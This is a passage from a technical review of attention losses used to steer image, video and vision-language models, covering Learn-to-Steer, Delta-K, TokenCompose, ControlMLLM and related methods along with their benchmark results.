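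To train the classifier, Yiflach and colleagues needed attention maps for pictures with a known layout. For the FLUX models they used 20,000 photographs and 4,000 synthetic images. A photograph has no attention maps, so they used inversion, which estimates the noise that the generator would have turned into a given picture with a given caption. They then recorded the maps as the generator removed that noise.

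### Relation leakage

The first classifiers had high accuracy in training but failed when Yiflach and colleagues used them to steer generation. To find the cause, they inverted pictures with false captions. When they captioned a dog to the left of a cat as being above it, the classifier predicted "above". It had learned to detect traces of the relation word in the attention maps instead of the layout. They call this "relation leakage".

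The traces probably come from the text encoder, which mixes some information from a word such as "left" into the vectors for the words after it.

Such a classifier makes a poor loss. During generation the prompt always contains the wanted relation, so the classifier can output "left of" wherever the dog is. The loss is then close to zero from the start, and its gradient provides little correction.

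The remedy inverts every training picture twice, once with its true caption and once with a caption that states a random false relation, and labels both sets of attention maps with the true layout. On validation prompts for FLUX.1-schnell, the share of correct pictures was 0.425 without the false captions and 0.57 with them.

Yiflach and colleagues say that this eliminates the leakage, but a classifier trained on their data could still benefit from the word when the layout is unclear. Half of the captions are true, so with four equally common relations, the one in the caption is correct half of the time and each of the other three a sixth of the time. Using three false captions for every true one would remove this advantage but require more inversions.

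### How well the learned loss works

The main test used GenEval's 100 prompts about position, with four pictures per prompt. The benchmark compares the centers of the boxes that its detector draws around the two objects. Yiflach and colleagues tested a hand-written spatial loss from an earlier method, FOR, and a competing method, COMPASS, which fine-tunes the generator on pictures with clear spatial relations.

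| Share of correct positions | Base model | Hand-written loss | Learn-to-Steer | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.52 | not tested |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

The learned loss beat the hand-written one on all four models, but the size of its advantage varied. On FLUX.1-dev, the hand-written loss achieved about 70% of the learned loss's improvement, compared with about 35% on FLUX.1-schnell. FLUX.1-dev is a diffusion transformer, so even a simple attention loss can make a large difference on this newer type of model.

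On Stable Diffusion 1.4, COMPASS did better than Learn-to-Steer, and its developers report an even higher score, 0.46. Much of its lead comes from "left of", where it was correct in 59.2% of pictures, compared with 40.8% for Learn-to-Steer. Learn-to-Steer scored higher on the spatial prompts of T2I-CompBench (0.278 against 0.254), another benchmark for prompts that combine several things, which has stricter rules for position. It also scored higher on types of object that neither method had seen in training (0.47 against 0.40).

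Retraining Stable Diffusion 2.1 with COMPASS lowered its color score from 0.85 to 0.71 and its counting score from 0.44 to 0.20. Learn-to-Steer leaves both scores unchanged because it runs only when a prompt contains a spatial relation. That is a practical advantage, but the unchanged scores don't show whether steering an object's position harms its color in the same image.

The classifier saw only single relations in training, yet the method also helped with prompts that contained several, which it handles one after another. With three objects and two relations, FLUX.1-dev was right in 5% of pictures, COMPASS in 14% and Learn-to-Steer in 36%. The last figure is close to the 37% (0.61²) we would expect if each relation succeeded independently 61% of the time. With five objects and three relations, Learn-to-Steer was right in 17% of pictures.

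On the same validation prompts for FLUX.1-schnell, a classifier trained on both photographs and synthetic images scored 0.57, compared with 0.365 for one trained on photographs alone and 0.373 for one trained on synthetic images alone. Photographs have more varied layouts, but their attention maps are noisy when many objects are present.

Another ablation shows why the position score can't be the only criterion. Averaging all the maps before classification raised the score on FLUX.1-dev's validation prompts from 0.70 to 0.78, but the pictures had dull, plain backgrounds, so Yiflach and colleagues kept the lower-scoring version. The stronger correction seems to have placed objects correctly partly by simplifying the scene.

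The method is also slow. It raises the time per picture from 11 seconds to 6 minutes on FLUX.1-dev and from 4.5 to 90 seconds on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Most of the benefit comes from the early steps. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, limiting repeated updates to the first 10% of the steps, with single updates afterward, cut the time to 25 seconds and lowered the validation score from 0.65 to 0.60.

Even with steering, about two in five FLUX.1-dev pictures were still wrong, some because an object was missing. The relations are also two-dimensional, so a spoon in front of a bear can count as "below" it. Methods that start from an explicit layout, drawn up by a language model that can also process images, reach 0.72 to 0.80 on the same benchmark, but their task is easier because the generator is told where to put each object.

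### Changing the keys

The methods so far leave the words' keys unchanged, which limits them when two words have similar keys. *Delta-K* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) changes the keys instead.

Their method first makes a quick preview with a quarter of the usual denoising steps. A vision-language model compares the preview with the prompt and lists which concepts are present and which are missing. The method then replaces the missing words in the prompt with placeholders and subtracts the key inputs of the masked prompt from those of the original:

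ΔK = K(prompt) − K(masked prompt)

This difference represents what the missing words contribute. During the first 10 denoising steps of the final picture, the method adds a multiple of it to the keys:

K′ = K + α_t ΔK

In the earlier toy example, the patch with the query (2, 1, 0, 1) gave a weight of 0.09 to "frog", whose key was (−1, 1, 0, 1). If ΔK for "frog" is (2, 0, 1, 0) and α_t is 0.5, the new key is (0, 1, 0.5, 1). The score for "frog" then rises from 0 to 1 and its weight rises to 0.21, although the patch itself has not changed.

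An attention loss sets the strength α_t. It compares the map of the missing concept with the average map of the concepts that were present in the preview:

L(α_t) = ‖A_missing(α_t) − A_present‖²

At each of the early steps, Wang and colleagues search for a value of α_t at which the gradient of this loss, summed over the layers, is close to zero. They adjust only this number, whereas Attend-and-Excite adjusts the whole latent.

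Taken literally, the formula sets an odd target. Its patch-by-patch comparison favors putting a missing cat in the same place as the dog that is already there, when the cat should appear elsewhere. In practice, α_t can do little more than strengthen or weaken a fixed change to the key, so the loss probably works mainly by controlling the strength of that change.

An ablation on SDXL, a larger U-Net model in the Stable Diffusion family, fits this reading. On complex prompts, the base model scored 0.3230. Adding ΔK with a strength that declined over the steps raised the score to 0.3402, and tuning the strength with the loss raised it to 0.3532. Adding ΔK without tuning thus gave more than half of the gain. Naming the missing concepts again in the prompt gave only 0.3303.

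Wang and colleagues also argue that the change barely affects concepts already in the picture, because ΔK is nearly perpendicular to those concepts' queries. Their proof assumes this, and the assumption is least plausible when the missing concept resembles one already present, such as a second dog in a picture that has only one.

### Does Attend-and-Excite still help?

Wang and colleagues ran several older methods on SDXL and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer with joint attention. The scores below are from T2I-CompBench, where higher is better.

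| Category | SDXL | with Attend-and-Excite | with Delta-K | SD 3.5 Medium | with Attend-and-Excite | with Delta-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.5849 | 0.6400 | 0.6371 | 0.7939 | 0.7959 | 0.8125 |
| Shape | 0.4667 | 0.4517 | 0.5119 | 0.5563 | 0.5612 | 0.5984 |
| Texture | 0.5279 | 0.5963 | 0.6218 | 0.7381 | 0.7262 | 0.7816 |
| Spatial relations | 0.2111 | 0.2212 | 0.2466 | 0.3053 | 0.3310 | 0.3487 |
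| Other relations | 0.3109 | 0.3142 | 0.3175 | 0.3146 | 0.3221 | 0.3331 |
| Complex prompts | 0.3230 | 0.3401 | 0.3532 | 0.3050 | 0.3122 | 0.3410 |

On SDXL, Attend-and-Excite raised the color score by 0.055, slightly more than Delta-K did. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, it raised the color score by only 0.002 and lowered the texture score by 0.012. Its average gain across the six categories fell from 0.023 on SDXL to 0.006 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. SynGen's average gain on the newer model was 0.003, and InitNO's was 0.010.

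A better base model leaves less to correct, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Delta-K still improved all six scores on Stable Diffusion 3.5, by 0.034 on average.

The older methods may also be less suited to joint attention, or they may have needed different settings. Chefer and colleagues chose their step size and thresholds for Stable Diffusion 1.4. These baseline results come from a paper proposing a competing method, so there was less reason to tune Attend-and-Excite than the new method. The table is good evidence that Attend-and-Excite gives little benefit on the newer model without careful adaptation, but weaker evidence that attention losses can't work there.

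Delta-K's lead also depends on which methods it is compared with. Wang and colleagues tested six other recent methods, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 the best of them averaged 0.5355 against Delta-K's 0.5358. On SDXL, the best averaged 0.4476 against 0.4480. These differences are too small to rank the methods. The paper's text also gives the gain in texture on SDXL as 0.1169, which is too high, since the scores differ by 0.0939.

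Not every measure shows the pictures matching their prompts better. CLIP similarity fell slightly with Delta-K, from 0.79 to 0.77 on SDXL and from 0.81 to 0.79 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. CLIP is a weak test of composition, but restoring a missing object should raise its score a little.

The evidence for FLUX.1-dev is mixed too. On prompts with five required elements, Delta-K raised the share of fully correct pictures from 0.07 to 0.09, and with seven elements it stayed at 0.03. The hand-written spatial loss achieved a much larger rise on the same model, from 0.20 to 0.49. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a loss's benefit depends more on whether it addresses something the model does badly than on whether the model is a transformer. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, Attend-and-Excite's largest gain was likewise in spatial relations, where the base score was among the lowest.

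### Attention losses in video models

Video generators are much larger, but researchers can use the same kind of update on them. Joseph, Mandel and Fried (2026), in *Latent Space Jam*, steered two video transformers, Wan 2.2 and LTX-2. The user draws a box for each object in each frame, and the loss compares the box with the attention map for the object's words:

L = Σ_objects KL(q ‖ p)

Here q is the uniform distribution over the positions inside the boxes, and p is the attention map, rescaled to sum to 1 over all positions and frames. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same. Because of the rescaling, the loss depends on where the attention lies, not on how much of it the words receive, so doubling a weak map for "frog" everywhere would leave the loss unchanged.

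Stronger updates kept objects closer to their boxes but made the video look worse. Joseph and colleagues therefore use two passes. In the first, they optimize hard for layout, even though the video looks bad. They then add noise to this video and denoise it again with the same model, which restores the appearance and mostly keeps the layout.

For clips with strong motion, viewers' average rating for visual quality rose from 4.68 after the first pass to 7.72 after the second, about the same as the unsteered model's 7.75. The rating for layout was 8.04, compared with 0.60 for the unsteered model, which was given only the text. The study covered only 15 videos.

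The comparison with editing the maps directly supports using a gradient. Joseph and colleagues ran TrailBlazer, an earlier method that overwrites attention weights, on the same Wan 2.2 model. They measured the area shared by an object and its box as a percentage of the total area the two cover together. For clips with several moving objects, this overlap after the second pass was 13.9% for TrailBlazer and 25.8% for the new method.

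Placement was still far from exact. On Wan 2.2, the overlap reached 50% in only 7% of frames for single objects with strong motion. A simple baseline that pasted separately generated objects into each frame reached 50% overlap in 23% of frames, but its objects did not interact properly.

The choice of layers for the loss also mattered. Three layers chosen at random from the early part of Wan 2.2 gave an overlap of 33.8% in the first pass, compared with 15.2% for three from the last part. Using few layers at low resolution also saves time. The first pass took 36 seconds, while the unsteered model needs more than 6 minutes for a full-resolution video.

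These results show that gradients through attention can control a large video transformer, but the task was to place objects in boxes supplied by the user, not to find and restore neglected objects. Both models also have separate cross-attention layers, so the results provide little evidence about the joint attention in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5.

Additional inputs and outputs create another difficulty. LTX-2 generates video and sound together, and each influences the other through dedicated attention layers. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (Polaczek, Kraicer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the prompt called for aparrot on a pirate's shoulder to speak while the pirate stayed silent. In the resulting video, the pirate spoke and had some of the parrot's features.

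Polaczek and colleagues corrected this by adding fixed amounts to the attention scores, without using a loss or a gradient. These amounts favored the right pairs of words, sounds and image regions and suppressed the wrong ones. Correcting only the attention to the text restored the pirate's appearance, but he still spoke. Correcting only the attention between sound and picture gave the parrot its voice, but the pirate kept the parrot's features. Both problems disappeared only when all the connections were corrected together. An attention loss on the prompt's words would likely have the same problem, since it wouldn't correct the attention between sound and picture.

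## What happens when such a loss trains the model itself?

Attend-and-Excite and the methods that followed it correct one picture or video at a time, so every prompt requires extra gradient steps. The same kind of loss can also train something reusable, such as the model's weights or a prompt. This idea began with classifiers, before Attend-and-Excite.

### Penalizing the wrong reasons

A classifier can predict correctly from a pattern that later stops holding. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) mentions a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. The model learned to associate asthma with lower risk because the asthma patients in its data had received better care. Measuring accuracy on similar data doesn't reveal such a mistake.

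Their remedy needs someone to mark the inputs that shouldn't matter. For training example n and input number d (a pixel, for instance), A_nd is 1 if the input is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The training loss is

L = cross-entropy + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The cross-entropy rewards correct labels, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The middle term is new. Its derivative measures how strongly the log probabilities, summed over the classes, react to a small change in the input, where ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to class k. A marked pixel with a derivative of 0.3 adds 0.09λ₁ to the loss, and one with a derivative of 0.1 adds 0.01λ₁. Unmarked pixels add nothing. Because the loss contains a derivative with respect to the input, training has to differentiate that derivative with respect to the weights.

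One experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a small gray square added in a corner of each image. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set but 55% on the test set, compared with 96% when it learned from normal digits. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, the network's test accuracy returned to the normal level.

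Ross and colleagues penalized gradients on irrelevant inputs but did not reward gradients on relevant ones. Even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient when the image is far from the boundary between two classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

The strength λ₁ is hard to choose by validation accuracy. Validation images usually contain the same misleading clue as the training images, so accuracy may be higher for a model that relies on it. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy. If the penalty is much larger, the network can lower the loss by ignoring its input, and its accuracy falls to the level of random guessing.

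The method can work with few annotations. On a toy dataset with two valid rules, annotating 50 examples (0.2% of the data) was enough to switch the network from one rule to the other, as long as every training batch included them. When nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant, researchers can train a series of networks, each penalized for using the inputs that the earlier ones used most, and an expert can choose among them.

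### Making CLIP use the whole prompt

CLIP's similarity score for a picture and a text can depend on only some of the words. Paiss, Chefer and Wolf (2022) set out to correct this in *No Token Left Behind*. In one of their examples, an image generator guided by CLIP was given the prompt "a photo of a strawberry muffin". The search started from pictures of strawberries, and the results were shaped like strawberries. CLIP's score had come mostly from "strawberry" and hardly at all from "muffin".

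The method keeps CLIP frozen. It computes a relevance map with the recipe of Chefer, Gur and Wolf, using CLIP's similarity score as the output y, which gives a relevance R for each word of the text. It then adds a loss on R while optimizing either a prompt or an image's latent.

The prompt experiments build on CoOp, an earlier method for classifying pictures with CLIP. Normally a person writes a template such as "a photo of a {label}", and CLIP compares the picture with the completed template for each class. CoOp replaces the template's words with vectors learned from a few labeled pictures. With only one picture per class, these vectors can pick up details unrelated to the class. In one case, CoOp classified a jigsaw as a maraca because CLIP's scores relied on the learned vectors instead of the class name.

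For each class c, the new method therefore measures

S(c) = (highest relevance of a word in the class name) / (total relevance of the rest of the prompt)

and adds to CoOp's usual classification loss

L = λ (−S(true class) + Σ S(c) over all false classes)

Suppose S is 0.5 for "jigsaw" and 0.8 for "maraca". With λ = 1 and only these two classes, the loss is 0.3. If S rises to 0.9 for "jigsaw" and drops to 0.2 for "maraca", the loss falls to −0.7. The false name, "maraca", should have little relevance because nothing in the picture matches it.

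The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, after learning from one picture per class. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 are two versions of CLIP's image encoder.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Hand-written prompt | CoOp | CoOp with relevance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 4 vectors | 58.18 | 57.63 | 59.05 |
| ResNet-50, 16 vectors | 58.18 | 54.45 | 58.13 |
| ViT-B/16, 4 vectors | 66.73 | 66.93 | 67.62 |
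| ViT-B/16, 16 vectors | 66.73 | 63.66 | 67.09 |

With four vectors, the relevance loss raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.42 points, to only 0.87 points above that of a hand-written prompt with no training. The gains are largest with 16 vectors, where CoOp overfits most. The loss also helps less with more data. With four pictures per class, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy only from 59.50% to 59.87%, as Paiss and colleagues report in their supplement. The relevance loss therefore seems to help mainly by reducing overfitting.

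The other use is closer to Attend-and-Excite. StyleCLIP edits a picture of a face by changing the latent of an image generator until CLIP finds the picture similar to a text. Asked for "a person with purple hair", it colored the shirt and the background. Paiss and colleagues added

L = −λ · (mean of R over the descriptive words)

so that the similarity had to come from "purple" and "hair". In a study with 46 people, the average rating for how well the picture matched this prompt rose from 1.17 to 2.29 out of 5. For "a man with a beard", it rose from 2.92 to 4.28, while the rating for preserving the person's identity fell from 3.61 to 2.23. StyleCLIP often left the face almost unchanged, which is an easy way to preserve identity. The ratings also cover only cases in which the two methods gave different pictures, so they overstate the average benefit.

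Attend-and-Excite, which shares an author with this work, kept the frozen model and the gradient step on a latent. It replaced CLIP's relevance with the generator's own cross-attention, and the mean with the score of the most neglected subject. The mean is weaker against neglect because relevances of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same mean as 0.5 and 0.5.

Paiss and colleagues also used CLIP's relevance over image patches to keep generated objects inside boxes. In CLIP's own relevance maps, agreement with the boxes was 62.6%, compared with 40.5% for the better baseline. This test favors their method, which optimizes the same maps. But the relative difference was larger when measured with a separate object detector, with an average precision of 26.2 compared with 8.0.

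### Fine-tuning a classifier on its relevance maps

In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) used a relevance loss to update a model's weights. The vision transformers they tested, which classify an image by processing its patches as tokens, often relied on the background. One model classified a lemon on grass as a golf ball, and another classified a bus in the snow as a snowplow.

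Their method fine-tunes an already trained classifier, which means that it continues the training briefly with a new loss. Let R be the relevance map for a class, S a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and S̄ its inverse. The first two terms are

L_bg = MSE(R ⊙ S̄, 0) and L_fg = MSE(R ⊙ S, 1)

where MSE is the mean squared difference. The background term pushes relevance outside the object toward 0, and the foreground term pushes relevance on the object toward 1. A third term acts on the classifier's output p:

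L_conf = −log p(predicted class)

This is the cross-entropy with the model's own prediction as the label. It falls from 0.51 to 0.11 as the probability of the predicted class rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The full loss is

L = 0.8 (2 L_bg + 0.3 L_fg) + 0.2 L_conf

The loss therefore penalizes an error in the background almost seven times as heavily as an equal error on the object. The foreground term has a low weight because a classifier should be free to focus on a distinctive detail, such as a zebra's stripes.

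The training set had 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through this set, on a single GPU. The masks came either from people or from TokenCut, an automatic method that needs no labels.

Averaged over seven models, accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and by 5.0 points on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It fell by 0.8 points on ImageNet. The automatic masks worked at least as well, with gains of 6.1 and 5.0 points and a loss of 0.5. The gain on sketches was only 0.9 points, which fits the idea that the models improved by relying less on backgrounds, since sketches often have none.

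The gains also extended beyond the 500 classes used in fine-tuning. On synthetic images that varied an object's rotation, accuracy rose by 4.8 points for the fine-tuning classes and by 6.5 for the others. But some objects are harder to recognize without their surroundings. On ImageNet-A, "pool table" was among the classes that lost the most accuracy, since photographs of pool tables tend to show other objects in front.

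Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf also fine-tuned five of the seven models with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. On ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, the older penalty kept ImageNet accuracy at 81.9% and raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 16.0% to 18.9%. The new method lowered ImageNet accuracy from 81.5% to 80.3% and raised ImageNet-A accuracy to 24.1%.

Part of this difference comes from the labels. The older penalty was used with the true labels, while the new loss uses the model's own predictions. With true labels instead, the new method reached 21.5% on ImageNet-A, which halves its lead, and its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 81.7%.

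### Why the maps can improve while accuracy falls

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf write that accuracy "plummets" without the confidence term, although the relevance maps come to resemble the object masks. This can happen because the background and foreground terms depend on where the relevance lies, not on which class it supports. If a model calls a cow a horse because of its body shape, the relevance for "horse" lies on the cow, so both terms are small even though the answer is wrong.

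Fine-tuning also changes weights that the classifier needs to tell cows from horses, and the two map terms don't penalize the loss of that ability. The confidence term helps preserve it indirectly by discouraging changes that make the model less certain of its current answers, most of which are already right. Because this term doesn't use the true label, it can't correct mistakes.

The published ablation shows a milder effect than the word "plummets" suggests, and only on one of the two models tested:

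| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, original | 81.5 | 16.0 | 35.1 |
| ViT-B, full loss | 80.3 | 24.1 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B, without the confidence term | 77.8 | 17.9 | 37.6 |
| DeiT-B, original | 80.8 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| DeiT-B, full loss | 80.5 | 17.2 | 35.9 |
| DeiT-B, without the confidence term | 81.0 | 15.5 | 36.1 |

ViT-B lost 3.7 points on ImageNet and most of its gain on ImageNet-A. DeiT-B, which is the same size but was trained with a different recipe, lost nothing on ImageNet. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf chose learning rates so that validation accuracy would fall by no more than 2 to 3 points, which may have limited the damage.

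Even so, improving the maps does not guarantee a better classifier. With the full loss, the overlap between ViT-B's relevance maps and the true object masks rose from 58.3% to 65.8%, but its ImageNet accuracy fell. The ablation removes one term at a time, so it doesn't include a model fine-tuned with the confidence term alone, which would help show how much the maps contribute to the gains.

### Training an image generator on its attention maps

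Wang, Sha and colleagues (2023) did include a control of this kind in *TokenCompose*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 4,526 captioned photographs, using losses on its cross-attention maps. Software picked out the nouns in each caption and drew a mask around each corresponding object, so nobody had to label the photographs by hand.

When the model trains on real photographs, the loss can compare the frog's attention map with the frog's actual location in the picture. Attend-and-Excite has no such location to compare against because the picture doesn't exist yet, so a strong peak anywhere in the map satisfies its loss.

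For each noun i, with attention map A_i and object region B_i, the token loss is

L_token = mean over nouns of (1 − Σ_{u∈B_i} A_i(u) / Σ_u A_i(u))²

The token loss is zero when all of the noun's attention falls inside its object. On a grid of four patches with the frog in the bottom two, the maps (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0, 0.01, 0.79) both have a token loss of zero, although the second puts almost no attention on half of the frog. Models trained with this loss alone tended to concentrate their attention on a small part of the object.

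The pixel loss counters this. It treats each attention weight as a guess about whether the patch belongs to the object and computes the cross-entropy with the mask:

L_pixel = −mean over patches of [M log A + (1 − M) log(1 − A)]

Here M is 1 inside the object and 0 outside it. In the example, the pixel loss is 0.46 for the first map and 1.21 for the second. The training objective adds both losses to the usual denoising loss of Rombach and colleagues.

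Wang and colleagues tested the result by generating pictures from prompts such as "a motorcycle to the left of an elephant" and using a detector to check whether both objects were present, regardless of their positions.

| Both objects present (%) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.86 | 47.82 |
| Fine-tuned without attention losses | 38.02 | 55.09 |
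| Fine-tuned with attention losses | 52.15 | 60.10 |

In the control (middle row), training on photographs of several objects with captions that name them helped even without the attention losses, perhaps because the original model lacked such examples. The attention losses added another 14.1 points on Stable Diffusion 1.4, nearly two thirds of the total gain, and 5.0 points on Stable Diffusion 2.1, about two fifths of the total.

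Fine-tuning without the attention losses also made the pictures less realistic. Wang and colleagues measured this with FID, which is lower when the statistics of generated pictures are closer to those of real ones. Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 raised its FID from 20.88 to 23.04 without the attention losses and lowered it to 20.19 with them.

The pixel loss alone brought no improvement, with 37.46% of pictures containing both objects. The token loss alone reached 49.85%, but its results varied between training runs. Applying the losses to every cross-attention layer in the U-Net's middle and later parts worked best, whereas limiting them to one resolution in the later part gave 41.66%.

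Attend-and-Excite scored 45.13% on the same test, between the control and the full method. When prompts named five common objects from the COCO dataset, TokenCompose more often showed at least three of them (76.16% of pictures, against 65.10% for Attend-and-Excite), but Attend-and-Excite more often showed all five (6.01%, against 3.28%). Wang and colleagues suspect that TokenCompose rarely shows all five because its training captions rarely name that many kinds of object. Attend-and-Excite makes its correction during generation, so it doesn't depend on such examples in the same way.

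### What the lasting correction costs

When the loss trains the model itself, the extra computation happens once, during training, instead of every time the model generates a picture. On an Nvidia RTX 3090, TokenCompose took 7.56 seconds per picture, practically the same as plain Stable Diffusion, while Attend-and-Excite, which makes its correction during generation, took 25.43 seconds.

| Method | Signal | What is updated | Annotation needed | Gain | Cost |
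|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues: gradient penalty | Gradient with respect to the input | All weights of a small network | Marks on irrelevant inputs | Digits with decoy squares: 55% to about 96% | Strength hard to choose; too much causes random guessing |
| Paiss and colleagues: prompt learning | Relevance of words in CLIP's score | Prompt vectors | One labeled picture per class | ImageNet, ResNet-50, 4 vectors: 57.63% to 59.05% | A new prompt for each version of CLIP |
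| Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf: relevance fine-tuning | Relevance of image patches | All weights of the classifier | Masks for 1,500 images, by hand or automatic | +5.8 points on ImageNet-A, +5.0 on ObjectNet | −0.8 points on ImageNet; 50 epochs on one GPU |
| Wang and colleagues: TokenCompose | Cross-attention maps | All weights of the U-Net | Captions and automatic masks for about 4,526 images | Both objects present: 29.86% to 52.15% | 24,000 steps on one GPU |
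| Attend-and-Excite | Cross-attention maps | Latent of one picture | List of subjects in the prompt | Both objects present: 29.86% to 45.13% | About 18 seconds more per picture |

The gains can't be compared across tasks, but the last two rows can be compared with each other because they come from the same test. For someone who generates many pictures of two or three objects, fine-tuning looks like the better choice. Its main drawback is that it might harm prompts that worked before. FID is an average over many pictures, so it could miss damage to a few kinds of prompt.

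### Later versions

Researchers have kept using such losses in training. Like TokenCompose, *VSC* (2025) compares cross-attention maps with segmentation maps, to make the attention maps more precise for prompts that combine several things. *Object-level Visual Prompts for Compositional Image Generation* (2025) describes a generator that takes pictures of objects as prompts. Its loss penalizes attention to an object's picture in regions where the object doesn't appear. Training updates only the added adapters and parts of the new cross-attention layers. The base generator stays frozen, which limits the risk to its existing abilities.

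*Seg4Diff* (2025) examines which layers to train in Stable Diffusion 3, a diffusion transformer. In this model's joint attention, image patches give the text far more weight than it would get if attention were spread evenly over all tokens. Blurring the image-to-text attention in some layers made the picture stop matching the prompt, but in others it changed little. The ninth block stood out, with attention maps that followed object outlines closely enough to serve as masks.

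*Seg4Diff* then fine-tuned selected layers of this kind on images with object masks, mainly to improve segmentation. It describes the improvement in generated images as "modest but consistent". A modest gain is plausible for a newer model, because the attention losses in TokenCompose had already improved Stable Diffusion 2.1 much less than 1.4.

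## Can the same method make language models use neglected text or images?

Language models neglect input too. A model can skip an instruction at the end of a long prompt, or describe an object that isn't in the picture it was given, an error called hallucination. Attention losses are most developed for vision-language models, which take a picture as input and answer questions about it in text, the reverse of an image generator.

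### What is different in a language model

An encoder turns the picture into hundreds or thousands of image tokens. These form a single sequence with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the question and the answer so far. Each token can attend only to earlier ones. The model writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token has its own attention weights.

The picture therefore competes with all the text for attention. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, found that the last answer token gives the image 10.9% of its attention in LLaVA-1.5 and 2.3% in Qwen2.5-VL, averaged over layers. Both models are openly available. Some of the remaining attention goes to tokens with little content, much as Stable Diffusion gives a high weight to its start marker. Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All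 Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, identify the system prompt and the previously generated token as two examples that get too much attention. They also found that attention within the image often goes to uninformative patches.

According to *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), models attend strongly to the image for the first few tens of generated tokens, then attend to it less and rely more on their own text. This decline may affect accuracy. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) found that weaker attention to the image predicted a higher rate of hallucinated objects in 500 captions from LLaVA-1.5.

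A low share of attention doesn't prove neglect, since a few patches may be enough to answer a question. Wu, Yu and Latecki (2026) give more direct evidence in *InCue*. They appended a second copy of the relevant region's image tokens to LLaVA-1.5's input, which raised accuracy by 12.1%, whereas copying the same number of tokens from the whole image raised it by 2.3%. The copy contained nothing new, so the model already had information that it wasn't using.

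Researchers have tried three ways to make models use neglected input. The first optimizes a temporary variable against an attention loss, as Attend-and-Excite does with the latent. The second trains the model's weights with such a loss. The third overwrites the attention weights without using a loss or a gradient.

### Optimizing the image tokens

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *ControlMLLM*, applied test-time optimization to a vision-language model. The user marks a region r of the picture, for example with a box, and asks about it. The method adds an array, which starts at zero, to the image tokens and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the loss

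L = (1 − Σ_{i∈r} A_i / Σ_i A_i)²

Here A_i is the attention that image token i gets from the text of the prompt. The formula is the same as TokenCompose's token loss, but the gradient changes the image tokens instead of the weights. If the region's share of the attention to the image rises from 20% to 60%, the loss falls from 0.64 to 0.16.

The method averages the maps over the prompt's text tokens and over the layers, without selecting particular heads or words, because a user can't easily tell which word matters most. It updates the image tokens about five times before the model writes its first token. All later tokens draw on the changed image tokens, so the correction lasts for the whole answer, even though the loss doesn't measure what those tokens attend to.

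The main test had 1,548 questions about which of two kinds of object was in the marked region. The wrong option was an object close to the right one. LLaVA-1.5 scored 54.7% without the region, slightly better than guessing, and 60.6% with the attention loss and a box. Ferret, a model trained to handle regions, scored 71.7%. On 1,372 similar questions about written text in pictures, the attention loss raised LLaVA's score from 53.6% to 61.2%, while Ferret scored 55.5%.

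Blurring everything outside the box worked much better than the attention loss, with 73.4% on the objects and 83.6% on the text. The attention loss achieved 31% of blurring's improvement on objects and 25% on text. Wu and colleagues include the blurring scores as an upper limit on what LLaVA can recognize, but anyone could also use blurring as a method, and it needs no gradient. However, it hides the surroundings, which some questions depend on.

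Too much optimization damages the answer. On 200 validation questions, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 61.0% after three updates and fell to 53.5% after the fourth. With a slightly larger step size, accuracy fell to 43.0%, which is worse than guessing. In one example, the model correctly called a hat red after one update. After four updates it added nonsense to the right answer, and after five it only repeated "The image of the image is a". ControlMLLM therefore averages successive updates and stops once the loss has changed by 25%.

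On one RTX 3090, the method increased the time to generate a very short answer from 1.2 to 3.6 seconds, and an answer of more than 400 tokens from 5.8 to 7.5 seconds. Memory use doubled from 7 to 14 GB. The gain was 2.7 points on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, compared with 5.9 on the 7-billion version. Wu and colleagues suspect that the larger model's greater number of attention maps makes optimization harder.

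*Test-Time Computing for Referring Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective successor, ControlMLLM++. It uses the attention of the token that starts the answer and focuses on the middle layers, where most of the attention between text and image occurs. It is also designed to make the model less likely to answer from the wording of the question alone.

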